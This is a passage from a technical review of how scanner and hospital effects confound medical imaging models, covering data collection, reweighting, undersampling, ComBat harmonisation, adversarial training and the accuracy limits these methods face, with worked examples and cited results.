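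The developer therefore has to decide when the model will be used before choosing its inputs. A model that ranks patients after doctors have started investigating can reasonably use the doctors' orders as inputs. A model meant to catch sepsis before anyone suspects it needs to be tested on predictions made before the first relevant order, and the test should be repeated with several definitions of "relevant order".

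## Collecting, pooling and weighting data to break the link

A link between scanner and disease usually enters a dataset when someone chooses which patients to include and when to examine them. Preventing it then takes little effort. Later, a developer can only discard or reweight patients already in the dataset, and neither helps if some kinds of patient are missing.

### Planning the collection

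Diseased and healthy patients should be scanned on the same machines over the same period. Enrolling one group after the other is risky even at a hospital that buys no new equipment, because engineers recalibrate scanners and manufacturers update the software. Suppose a study enrols 300 diseased patients from January to June and 300 healthy ones from July to December, both at a steady rate, and an engineer recalibrates the scanner at the end of April. Then 200 of the diseased patients and none of the healthy ones are scanned before the change. By the formula for two sites, a rule that predicts disease only from whether a scan came before or after the recalibration has an AUC of (1 + 0.67 − 0)/2, or 0.83. If the study enrols both groups at steady rates all year, that AUC is 0.5 regardless of the recalibration date.

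The study should also record the scanner's serial number, software version, protocol, department and date for every image, and who assigned the label.

*Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a plan for a system that grades prostate cancer from biopsy images. The hospitals that supplied the slides selected patients in different ways, so the mix of cancer grades differs between scanners.

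The researchers address this partly by using repeated scans of 287 slides from a Swedish screening trial, each imaged on five scanners. Because every scanner imaged the same cancers, the scanner carries no information about the grade in this set. The researchers also train on these scans, except those from one scanner reserved for testing. Rescanning a glass slide is easy, while a second CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation. But rescanning doesn't remove differences between the laboratories that stained the tissue. The researchers therefore plan to sample slides for the whole training set so that neither laboratory nor scanner is correlated with the grade.

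Labels need the same care, because pathologists often disagree about grades. One experienced pathologist regraded between 41 and 72 slides from each of nine collections. If the system's grades match the local grades less well at one hospital but match this pathologist's as well as they do elsewhere, the cause is probably local grading rather than the scanner.

Pathologists also mark cancers on the glass with a pen, and a model could use these marks as a shortcut. Mulliqi and colleagues masked the background of every image, which hid marks beside the tissue. Where they controlled the scanning, they washed and rescanned slides with marks on the tissue itself. They excluded slides they could not clean.

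Finally, they reserve test slides from laboratories and scanners that supplied no training data. Testing on these slides can reveal a shortcut, but only the sampling and cleaning make the system less likely to learn one.

### Adding a second hospital

Many developers have no say in how data are collected and have to combine existing datasets. The usual advice is that more data from more hospitals makes a model more reliable. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this on four public collections of chest X-rays with nine labels: seven diseases, "any of the seven" and "no finding". Prevalence varied widely between the collections.

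| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

For each label, the researchers trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested both networks on held-out images from the two hospitals. The 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 settings. They trained every network three times from different random starts.

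They scored the networks by *worst-group accuracy*, which here is the lowest accuracy among four groups (diseased and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals). A network cannot raise this score by doing better on one group at the expense of another.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. The test favoured pooling, because the added images came from one of the two hospitals used for testing. Part of the benefit in the other settings came from having more images. When Compton and colleagues kept the training set at its original size, including images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings.

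Adding another hospital's data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, but it rarely helped with pneumonia and often did serious damage. Pneumonia is harder to see, which may make a network more likely to rely on which hospital an image came from. For most diseases, the result was also worse when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one. Adding the NIH images, which have the lowest rate of pneumonia, lowered the score in 59% of settings, compared with 33% for MIMIC-CXR.

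### What the four groups reveal

Compton and colleagues sort the four groups into two larger ones. The *shortcut group* contains the patients whom a rule based only on the hospital would classify correctly, namely the diseased patients at the high-prevalence hospital and the healthy patients at the other. The *leftover group* contains everyone else. If a network starts to use the hospital, it should improve on the shortcut group and get worse on the leftover group, whereas getting better at reading lungs should not make it worse on either.

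Suppose disease prevalence is 30% at hospital A and 2% at hospital B, and a model reports disease whenever its estimated probability exceeds 50%. If the model is trained only on data from A, it estimates a 63% probability of disease for every patient with the shadow, so it reports disease in all of them at both hospitals. If it is trained on data from both, it can recognise the scanner and estimates only 7.5% for patients with the shadow at B, so it does not report disease in them.

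| Group | Kind | Accuracy, trained on A | Accuracy, trained on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased at A | Shortcut | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy at B | Shortcut | 80% | 100% |
| Healthy at A | Leftover | 80% | 80% |
| Diseased at B | Leftover | 80% | 0% |

The extra data reduce worst-group accuracy from 80% to 0%. In the real experiments, the second hospital did harm in 47 settings. In 37 of them, accuracy rose on the shortcut group and fell on the leftover group. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy was part of the leftover group.

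The example also shows a weakness of worst-group accuracy. The 7.5% is the correct probability at B, and the AUC within B is still 0.80. The model misses every diseased patient there only because the cut-off is 50%, and a lower one would find 80% of them again. Compton and colleagues' networks had one output for each answer, and the usual rule of choosing the larger output amounts to a 50% cut-off. That may be why their scores were so low, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16 for pneumonia. A fall in worst-group accuracy can therefore mean that the network is worse at separating patients with the disease from those without it, or only that it has learned how rare the disease is at one hospital. The AUC within each hospital helps to tell these apart.

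Compton and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the embeddings of their disease networks to predict the hospital, separately for diseased and healthy patients. The classifiers distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, even when the network had not been trained on images from those hospitals. Predicting the disease from the same embeddings gave an accuracy of only 70% to 80%.

They then trained networks to identify the hospital from a square cut out of the centre of the image, using equal numbers of images from each of the four hospitals. The accuracy was 99.9% for the whole image, 90.4% for a square of 32 by 32 pixels and 73.0% for one of 8 by 8, which is about a thousandth of the image. Guessing would give 25%. Even with the smallest square, the networks separated MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest 99.6% of the time, so nearly all their mistakes were confusing MIMIC-CXR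 with CheXpert or NIH with PadChest.

### Weighting each patient

If the hospital stays visible, the developer can instead make it uninformative about the disease. Let *P* be the distribution of the training data, with image *x*, label *y* and site *s*. The aim is a distribution *Q* in which patients with a given label at a given site look exactly as before, but label and site are independent:

$$Q(x,y,s)=P(x\mid y,s)\,P(y)\,P(s)$$

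Since P(x | y, s) is P(x, y, s) divided by P(y, s), this equals

$$Q(x,y,s)=P(x,y,s)\times w(y,s),\qquad w(y,s)=\frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}$$

An average over *Q* is an average over the real data in which each patient counts *w* times. Training minimises an average error, so the developer multiplies each patient's error by *w*. Dividing the numerator and denominator of *w* by P(s) gives P(y)/P(y | s), the form Puli and colleagues use. For a diseased patient, this is the overall prevalence divided by the prevalence at the patient's site.

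For hospitals A and B, whose joint prevalence is 16%, the weights are as follows.

| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased at A | 300 | 0.16/0.30 = 0.53 | 160 |
| Healthy at A | 700 | 0.84/0.70 = 1.2 | 840 |
| Diseased at B | 20 | 0.16/0.02 = 8 | 160 |
| Healthy at B | 980 | 0.84/0.98 = 0.86 | 840 |

After weighting, both hospitals have a prevalence of 16%, and the site-only AUC is 0.50.

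The drawback is that the 20 diseased patients at B carry half the total weight of the diseased group, so each counts as much as 15 diseased patients at A. Two wrong labels among those 20 do as much damage as 30 wrong labels at A. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted patients that would be as informative is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which gives 75 for the 320 diseased patients and 1,633 for the 1,680 healthy ones.

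Weighting can also have little effect on a large neural network. Such a network may fit every training example almost perfectly, and multiplying an error of nearly zero by a weight of 8 changes little. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, mention this as a reason reweighting may do worse than other ways of balancing the data.

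### Discarding patients instead

Undersampling removes the link by leaving patients out. There are several ways to do this for A and B, and some leave out many more patients than others.

| Method | Diseased at A | Healthy at A | Diseased at B | Healthy at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 300 | 700 | 20 | 980 | 2,000 |
| Match A to B's prevalence | 14 | 700 | 20 | 980 | 1,714 |
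| Match B to A's prevalence | 300 | 700 | 20 | 47 | 1,067 |
| Make all four groups equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Of the methods that discard patients, matching A's prevalence to B's keeps the most, but it discards 286 of A's 300 diseased cases, which are scarce. Matching B to A discards only healthy patients, and Compton and colleagues chose this method. Repeating B's diseased patients would discard no one, but each would have to appear 21 times to bring B's prevalence to 30%, and a network may memorise them.

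Each method also builds a different prevalence into the model. For a patient with the shadow, an ideal model gives 43% at both hospitals after reweighting, 7.5% after matching A to B, 63% after matching B to A, and 80% with four equal groups. Each hospital still has to correct the output for its own prevalence.

Compton and colleagues repeated their experiment with B-to-A matching. In the 47 settings where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45, and in 33 of these the model trained on balanced data from both hospitals also beat the one trained on a single hospital. Their breakdown by hospital implies that one hospital was better than two in 21 of all 108 settings after balancing, down from 47.

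Balancing did less well where pooling had already helped, lowering the score in 26 of those 61 settings, probably because it removed data. When the training sets were kept the same size, balancing lowered the score in 16% of all settings, compared with about a quarter when the sizes differed. It helped most when the two prevalences were far apart. Compton and colleagues did not test reweighting, which would have kept all the images.

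### Where balancing fails

After balancing, the hospital alone no longer helps predict the disease, but it can still help when combined with the image. Puli and colleagues attribute this to features that mix information about the disease and the hospital.

Suppose both the disease and the scanner affect how bright an image is. On scanner A, 90% of diseased and 60% of healthy patients have a bright image. On scanner B, the shares are 40% and 10%. In balanced data, with half of each group on each scanner, 65% of diseased and 35% of healthy patients have a bright image. A model trained on these data learns that brightness suggests disease, with an AUC of 0.65. In a hospital group that sends 90% of diseased patients to scanner B and 90% of healthy ones to scanner A, 45% of diseased and 55% of healthy patients have a bright image. The model's AUC there is 0.45, worse than chance.

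The model fails because it can't identify the scanner from the image. If it could, it would compare brightness with what is normal for that scanner, and its AUC in the new group would be 0.64. Balancing is therefore least reliable when the image only partly reveals the site. Results from Compton and colleagues hint at this. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the networks' embeddings predicted the hospital with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other labels.

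Puli and colleagues' method combines weighting with a penalty that discourages the network from using such mixed features. They tested it on pneumonia detection. In the training data, 90% of the diseased images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test data reversed this. The classes were equal in size, so guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network correctly classified 89% of held-out images that kept the training link but 37% of the test images. Their method reached 61% on the test images. It used the outer border of each image in place of a hospital label, which suggests that weighting is possible even where nobody recorded the site. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from the penalty.

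Schrouff and colleagues deliberately caused several failures using images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to tell small digits from large ones on images where a band of coloured noise at the top was correlated with the answer, then tested it on images without that correlation.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to digit | 72% | 38% |
| Balanced on colour | 88% | 84% |
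| Balanced on colour, with a second linked mark | 65% | 56% |
| Balanced, but colour depends on both digit and hidden factor | 67% | 0% |

The situation in the third row is the most likely to occur in a hospital. If a developer balances disease across hospitals, any link between disease and department remains, and the network can use it. The fourth row is an extreme case of a mixed feature.

Balancing can even create a shortcut when doctors assign the labels by looking at the images. Suppose radiologists at A and B label 60% of images with a certain shadow as diseased, and label no other images as diseased. At A, 500 of 1,000 images have the shadow, and 300 get the label. At B, about 33 have it, and 20 get the label. The prevalences are again 30% and 2%, but an image with the shadow has a 60% chance of the label at either hospital, so knowing the scanner doesn't improve the prediction. After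 weighting, the chance is 40% at A and 93% at B, so a network can now predict the label better by recognising the scanner. Developers should therefore find out how the labels were assigned before balancing the data. Schrouff and colleagues recommend leaving such data unbalanced and constraining the model during training instead.

### When each site has only one diagnosis

Weighting needs patients in every combination of site and label. Suppose all the diseased patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, as in many COVID-19 datasets. P(y | s) is then 1 for every patient, so each patient's weight is the share of all patients with the same diagnosis. With 500 patients from each source, every weight is 0.5 and the link between source and diagnosis is as strong as before. Undersampling also fails, because matching the two sources would mean discarding every patient.

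Chowdhury and Kamal (2026), in *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection*, predicted cancer type from gene activity in tumours from the TCGA archive. Their 8,374 development tumours came from 672 site codes. Each code had only one type of cancer, so weighting by code cannot separate site code from cancer type.

To measure how much this might matter, they kept each site code entirely in the training data or entirely in the validation data. Balanced accuracy over the 33 cancer types fell only from 0.947 to 0.920, and most of the fall came from colon and rectal cancer. The share of colon cancers that the classifier recognised fell from 85% to 58%, and the share of rectal cancers from 68% to 33%, nearly always because it confused the two. With other assignments of sites, the drop for colon cancer ranged from zero to about the same size,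 while the drop for rectal cancer was always large.

These results don't show what caused the fall. The classifier may have learned how each site handled its samples, or the patients may have differed between sites. Some of the fall may also come from lost training data, because a single code supplied 44% of the rectal tumours. One form of leukaemia came from a single site, so when that site was held out, the classifier had no examples to learn from and recognised no cases.

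One hospital often has several codes, so a developer who groups codes by institution recovers some overlap. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) matches 395 codes to 147 institution names. One of the test sets that Grisi and colleagues use has four cancer types from four centres, and weighting is possible within a selection like that. Grouping by hospital may be too coarse, however, if a hospital collected its colon and rectal cancers in separate projects with different procedures.

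Labels other than cancer type can vary within a site, which lets the developer measure how much site differences inflate a model's score. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks on TCGA slides to predict 58 features, such as mutations and tumour stage, in six cancers. They compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that keeps each site in a single fold and gives every fold a similar share of patients with the feature. When sites were kept whole, the AUC was on average 0.069 lower, and 20 of the 56 features that networks could predict in ordinary cross-validation were no longer detectable. A network can still learn to recognise the site under this split, but doing so no longer raises its score.

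A developer can also compare each patient's score only with those of patients who have the same site code. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) tested five pathology models this way. The AUC for predicting whether a tumour has many mutations fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.60–0.69, while the AUC for predicting mutations in the gene TP53 fell by only 0.03 to 0.05. Since each code has one cancer type, the first drop includes any gain from recognising the cancer type, which can be legitimate.

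If a site has no patients with a particular label, the remedy is to collect some. Suppose one source has 500 diseased patients and another has 500 healthy ones, and the developer adds 25 healthy patients from the first and 25 diseased patients from the second. Weighting can then break the link between site and label, but each new patient has a weight of 10.5, and the 525 diseased patients give only about as much precision as 95 equally weighted ones. With 100 new patients from each source, the weight falls to 3 and the 600 diseased patients give about as much precision as 333. A shortage of such patients also limits methods that adjust the features or the model instead.

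## Removing scanner and hospital effects from the data or the model

Developers who cannot change which patients are in the dataset can still try to remove the effects of site from the data or the model. Statistical *harmonisation* adjusts the measurements before training. Other methods change the training so that the site cannot be predicted from the network's embedding. When disease and site are correlated in the data, both approaches tend to remove some of the disease signal along with the site effects.

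### ComBat step by step

The most common harmonisation method in brain imaging is *ComBat*, which researchers first developed to correct differences between batches of gene-activity measurements. It works on a table with one row per patient and one column per feature, such as the thickness of a brain region or one number of an embedding. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging*, write the value of feature *f* for patient *i* at site *s* as

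$$y_{isf}=\alpha_f+x_i\beta_f+\gamma_{sf}+\delta_{sf}\,\varepsilon_{isf}$$

Here α is the feature's overall level, *x* contains the patient's covariates, such as age and sex, and β gives their effects on the feature. The site adds a shift γ and multiplies the random variation ε by a scale δ. ComBat takes four steps.

1. It estimates α and β for each feature by regression, subtracts α + *x*β from every value, and divides by the feature's spread so that all features are on one scale.
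2. For each site and feature, it takes the mean and variance of what remains as rough estimates of the shift and the scale.
3. It pulls each rough estimate towards the site's average over all features.
4. It subtracts the shift, divides by the scale, and adds α + *x*β back.

In the feature's own units, and with asterisks for the estimates after step 3, the result is

$$y^{\text{ComBat}}_{isf}=\frac{y_{isf}-\hat\alpha_f-x_i\hat\beta_f-\gamma^*_{sf}}{\delta^*_{sf}}+\hat\alpha_f+x_i\hat\beta_f$$

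The pooling in step 3 helps small sites. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* explains that ComBat assumes the shifts follow a normal distribution and estimates that distribution from all the features. Suppose a site's rough shift for one feature is 0.5 standard deviations, and its shifts across all features have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1. With 10 patients, ComBat uses a shift of 0.35 for that feature. With 100 patients it uses 0.47, because the larger sample makes the site's own estimate more reliable.

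ComBat needs sites with similar people. Kim and colleagues drew subsets of different sizes and age mixes from two matched studies of ageing, and checked whether ComBat still gave the same relationship between age and a measure of brain tissue. It did so reliably when the total sample exceeded 162 people and mean ages differed by less than four years. Checking the model's assumption of normally distributed errors did not reveal when the estimates were unreliable.

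### When site and disease coincide

Suppose a disease shrinks the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, from 4.0 to 3.0 ml. Hospital F supplies 90 diseased and 10 healthy people, hospital G supplies 10 diseased and 90 healthy people, and G's scanner adds 0.2 ml to every measurement. The simplest correction, *centring*, shifts the measurements so that both hospitals have the same average. ComBat without the diagnosis as a covariate does much the same, and also adjusts the spread.

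| Group | People | Measured (ml) | After centring | With diagnosis as a covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased at F | 90 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Healthy at F | 10 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Diseased at G | 10 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Healthy at G | 90 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Average difference, healthy minus diseased | | 1.16 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The hospitals' averages differ by 1.0 ml, of which the scanners account for 0.2 ml and differences between the patients for 0.8 ml. Centring removes the whole 1.0 ml. The true difference between patients with and without the condition is also 1.0 ml. The scanners inflate it to 1.16 ml, and centring then reduces it to 0.36 ml, so the error grows from 0.16 ml to 0.64 ml.

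With the diagnosis as a covariate, ComBat compares diseased people with diseased people and healthy with healthy, and finds the correct shift of 0.2. This does not work if F has only diseased patients and G only healthy ones, because the difference between F and G could then come from the scanner, the disease or any mix of the two, and each explanation fits the data equally well.

Keeping the diagnosis in the adjustment also makes later analyses overstate their precision. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) calculates the size of this error. Only comparisons within a hospital carry information about the disease. A hospital with 90 people in one diagnostic group and 10 in the other provides 1/(1/90 + 1/10) = 9 units of precision, so F and G together provide 18. An analyst who treats the adjusted data as one sample of 100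 and 100 would count 50 units and report a standard error 1.7 times too small. Adding patients in the same proportions would not fix this. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version. After ComBat with the treatment kept, 2,011 genes appeared to differ in activity, compared with 11 when the statistical model itself accounted for the batches.

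ComBat poses a further problem for prediction models because it would need the diagnosis of each new patient. Suppose a scanner adds no shift but doubles the spread of the measurements, and a new patient measures 3.5 ml. The adjusted value is (3.5 − 3.0)/2 + 3.0 = 3.25 ml if the developer enters the patient as diseased, and (3.5 − 4.0)/2 + 4.0 = 3.75 ml if the developer enters the patient as healthy. The model's input therefore depends on the diagnosis it is meant to predict.

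Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the effect of leakage on harmonization using brain scans of healthy people. In one test, they predicted age using 200 scans from each of four collections, with a separate age range for each collection. In another, they predicted sex using two collections, one of which contained 95% of the women. They repeated both tests with the same mix of people in every collection.

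| Method | Age error in years, ages differ by site | Age error in years, same ages | AUC for sex, sexes differ by site | AUC for sex, same mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ComBat, target not kept | 15.9 | 6.0 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| ComBat, target kept, using the test labels | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.1 | 6.3 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Without the target as a covariate, ComBat removed so much of the age signal that the model predicted the average age for everybody. *PrettYharmonize*, developed in the same study, avoids leaking the target by harmonising each test patient once for each possible target value and training another model to combine the resulting predictions. On simulated data in which only the site predicted the label, it reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

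The method's low age error is weaker evidence because age was linked to collection in the same way in the training and test scans, so a method could lower its error by using that link. Where the link was absent, none of the methods improved much on the raw data.

*ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) recommends estimating the shift and scale from healthy people only, then applying them to everyone. At F and G, the healthy people measure 4.0 and 4.2 ml, which gives the correct shift. New patients' measurements can be corrected without a diagnosis, but the estimate for F then depends on 10 people. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) adds that clinical datasets often don't show clearly who is healthy, and patients mistaken for healthy controls bias the estimate again.

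### Training a network to hide the site

Neural networks can learn to drop the site during training. One approach uses an *adversary*, a second classifier that tries to name the site from the embedding. The main network has to predict the diagnosis while making the adversary fail, so it minimises

$$L=L_{\text{diagnosis}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{site}}$$

where each *L* is a prediction error and λ sets how much hiding the site matters. In each round of training, the adversary adjusts its weights to name the site better. The signal that would normally tell the main network how to help the adversary passes through a step that reverses its sign, so the main network changes in the direction that makes the site harder to name.

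Another approach splits the embedding into two parts, one for the diagnosis and one for the site, and penalizes any statistical dependence between them. *Distance correlation* measures whether patients who are far apart in one part are also far apart in the other. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other, and estimating it requires an extra network.

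Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and scans of the retina. On the X-rays, the networks had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex. On the retinal scans, they had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), and the confounder was a filter that the researchers added to some images to imitate a scanner's noise pattern. In training, the confounder and the label were linked in 95% of the images, so nearly all patients with fluid, for example, were of one sex. In the test sets, the link was either absent or reversed.

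Some networks also trained on data that the researchers rebalanced by repeating images from the rare combinations. The last column shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the patient's sex from the part of the embedding that predicts fluid. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Method | AUC, X-rays, no link | AUC, X-rays, reversed link | AUC, retina, reversed link | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
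| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing only | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
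| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

Müller and Berens recommend distance correlation with rebalancing. On the X-rays, however, adding distance correlation to rebalancing hid the patient's sex better but did not improve the diagnosis by more than the variation between training runs (about four points). It did help on the retina scans. Mutual information without rebalancing did as well as distance correlation with rebalancing, but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays instead of 3.

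*Maximum mean discrepancy* probably gave weak results because the researchers used it to compare the distribution of one part of the embedding with that of the other. Two identical parts have the same distribution, so this penalty can be zero even when the parts are completely dependent.

Hiding a confounder from a model lowers its performance on data where the confounder is still linked to the label. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on the same X-rays in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*. The mutual information penalty raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.88 on data where the link was reversed, but lowered it from 0.99 to 0.94 on held-out data where the link was the same as in training.

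In the 2026 benchmark, the methods also made little difference on the digits until the link between confounder and label held in more than 85% of the training images, and on the retina scans until about 90%. On the X-rays, they helped at weaker links. Each confounder had only two values, and the training data recorded it for every image. This is easier than correcting for dozens of scanners with unknown settings.

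### The limit that prevalence sets

A network that removes all information about the hospital must flag the same share of patients as diseased at every hospital. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this reduces accuracy whenever prevalence differs between hospitals. They wrote about social groups such as men and women, but the proof applies to any two groups.

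Let *q* be the share of patients that the model flags at both hospitals. A hospital's error rate is the average of |*y* − ŷ|, where *y* is the true diagnosis and ŷ the prediction, each 0 or 1. An average of absolute differences is at least as large as the difference between the averages, so the error rate at A is at least |π<sub>A</sub> − *q*|, and at B at least |π<sub>B</sub> − *q*|. Adding them gives

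$$\text{Err}_A+\text{Err}_B\;\ge\;|\pi_A-q|+|q-\pi_B|\;\ge\;|\pi_A-\pi_B|$$

If a disease affects 30% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B, a model that flags the same share of patients at both must have error rates that sum to at least 28 percentage points. At least one hospital therefore has an error rate of 14% or more. A model that flags 30% of patients at both hospitals could be right about everyone at A, but at B it would flag 300 of every 1,000 patients when only 20 are ill.

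The bound matters most for accurate models. A rule that calls everyone healthy satisfies independence, and its error rates of 30% and 2% sum to only 4 points above the minimum. But a model with 5% errors at each hospital cannot make predictions that are independent of the site. When each source has only one diagnosis, as in many COVID-19 datasets, the error rates under independence must sum to 100%, which is no better than calling everyone healthy.

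In practice, adversarial training achieves only approximate independence. If the shares of flagged patients can differ by 10 points, the same argument gives a minimum of 18 points instead of 28.

### Independence given the label

A less strict requirement is that the prediction be independent of the site among diseased patients, and separately among healthy ones. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) uses the common name for this condition, *equalised odds*. In the running example, a rule that flags every patient with the shadow meets the condition because it flags 80% of diseased and 20% of healthy patients at both hospitals. It flags 38% of all patients at A and 21% at B, which is appropriate because more patients at A are ill. A perfect model also meets the condition, so the prevalence bound does not apply. To train for equalised odds, the developer can use separate adversaries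 for diseased and healthy patients, so that differences in prevalence no longer help the adversaries predict the site.

A developer cannot demand both kinds of independence at once. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that features which satisfy both carry no information about the diagnosis when prevalence differs. Let *u* be the share of diseased patients flagged and *v* the share of healthy ones, the same at both hospitals. The model flags π*u* + (1 − π)*v* of all patients at a hospital with prevalence π. If this share is equal at A and B, then

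$$(\pi_A-\pi_B)(u-v)=0$$

so *u* = *v*, and the model flags diseased and healthy patients equally often.

They also show that *u* − *v* can be at most the permitted violation of the two conditions divided by the prevalence gap. For A and B, a total violation of 10 points limits *u* − *v* to 0.36. The shadow rule has *u* − *v* = 0.6, which requires a violation of 0.6 × 28 = 16.8 points, the difference between the 38% and 21.2% that it flags. Smola and Smola trained adversarial and similar networks on data about income and reoffending, and most kept much less information than the bound permits.

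Independence given the label assumes that every site has both diagnoses, and that a diagnosis means the same thing and the disease looks the same at every site. If one region refers patients early and another late, forcing the two groups of diseased patients to look alike discards the size of the shadow, which is useful in both regions. If one hospital's program misses many cases, its "healthy" group will include sick people, and training will match that group with one that doesn't.

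### The worst scanner

Scanners differ in image quality as well as in the marks they leave on images. If a model is invariant to the scanner and the disease is equally common on each one, its predictions carry no more information about the disease than images from the worst scanner do. Moyer and Golland call this "worst scanner syndrome".

Their proof uses mutual information, written *I*. The embedding *z* comes from the image *x*, and processing cannot add information, so at each site

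$$I(y;z\mid s)\le I(y;x\mid s)$$

If the embeddings of diseased patients have the same distribution at every site, and those of healthy patients do too, then the left-hand side is the same at every site. It therefore cannot exceed the smallest right-hand side, which belongs to the worst scanner. The same limit applies to the prediction because it is computed from the embedding.

Moyer and Golland state the result for embeddings that are independent of the site overall, but the proof needs independence within each diagnosis. Suppose two scanners each image the same number of patients, half of whom are ill. The model is always right on one scanner, but the images from the other are pure noise, so it guesses. It flags half the patients on both, so its predictions are independent of the scanner overall. Yet it is right for 75% of all patients, so its accuracy is not limited to the 50% it gets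 on the worse scanner.

Making a model's predictions independent of the scanner given the label avoids the bound set by differences in prevalence, but it limits the model to the accuracy achievable on the worst scanner. Suppose a worn scanner shows the shadow in only 60% of diseased and 40% of healthy patients, so that its AUC is 0.60 instead of the good scanner's 0.80. A model with the same detection and false alarm rates on both scanners can then reach an AUC of at most 0.60 on the good one, and has to discard the extra information in the better images.

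Moyer and Golland also consider a diagnosis that occurs at only one site, such as a rare tumour treated at one clinic. Predicting it correctly reveals the site, so an invariant model has to get it wrong. They don't advise against these methods, but they expect the best model to be only partly invariant. A developer can find the right degree of invariance by raising λ gradually and comparing the AUC within each hospital before and after.

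### Pathology models with a growing link

In September 2026, Carretero and colleagues tested how much of a foundation model's information about the centre ends up in the diagnosis, and whether ComBat prevents this. They used six pathology foundation models and four sets of slides, each limited to two centres.

| Dataset | Task | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| AI4SKIN | Benign or malignant skin tumour | 626 |
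| CAMELYON16 | Breast cancer spread to a lymph node, or not | 399 |
| TCGA-BRCA | Ductal or lobular breast cancer | 204 |
| TCGA-NSCLC | Two types of lung cancer | 266 |

The researchers left the foundation models unchanged and trained small classifiers that combine the embeddings of a slide's patches into one prediction. The training sets always had the same number of slides, but the link between class and centre rose in steps from a Cramér's V of 0 to 1, where each centre supplied only one class. Class and centre were never linked in the test slides, so any drop in accuracy came from the training data. The researchers repeated each step with ten random training sets in each of five cross-validation folds, and used two classifier designs, ABMIL and TransMIL.

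Balanced accuracy fell across models and datasets as the link grew stronger. Only CONCH and KEEP, the two models trained with text, stayed accurate when the link was strong, and mainly on the breast cancer types.

Carretero and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under balanced accuracy plotted against V. This score mixes accuracy with robustness, because a classifier that falls steadily from 90% to 50%, the level of guessing, would score the same 70 as one that stays at 70% throughout. The table shows the averages over the four datasets for ABMIL, which scored higher than TransMIL for five of the six models.

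| Foundation model | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0 | 84.0 |
| KEEP | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| UNI2 | 71.9 | 70.7 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Kaiko | 67.3 | 67.1 |

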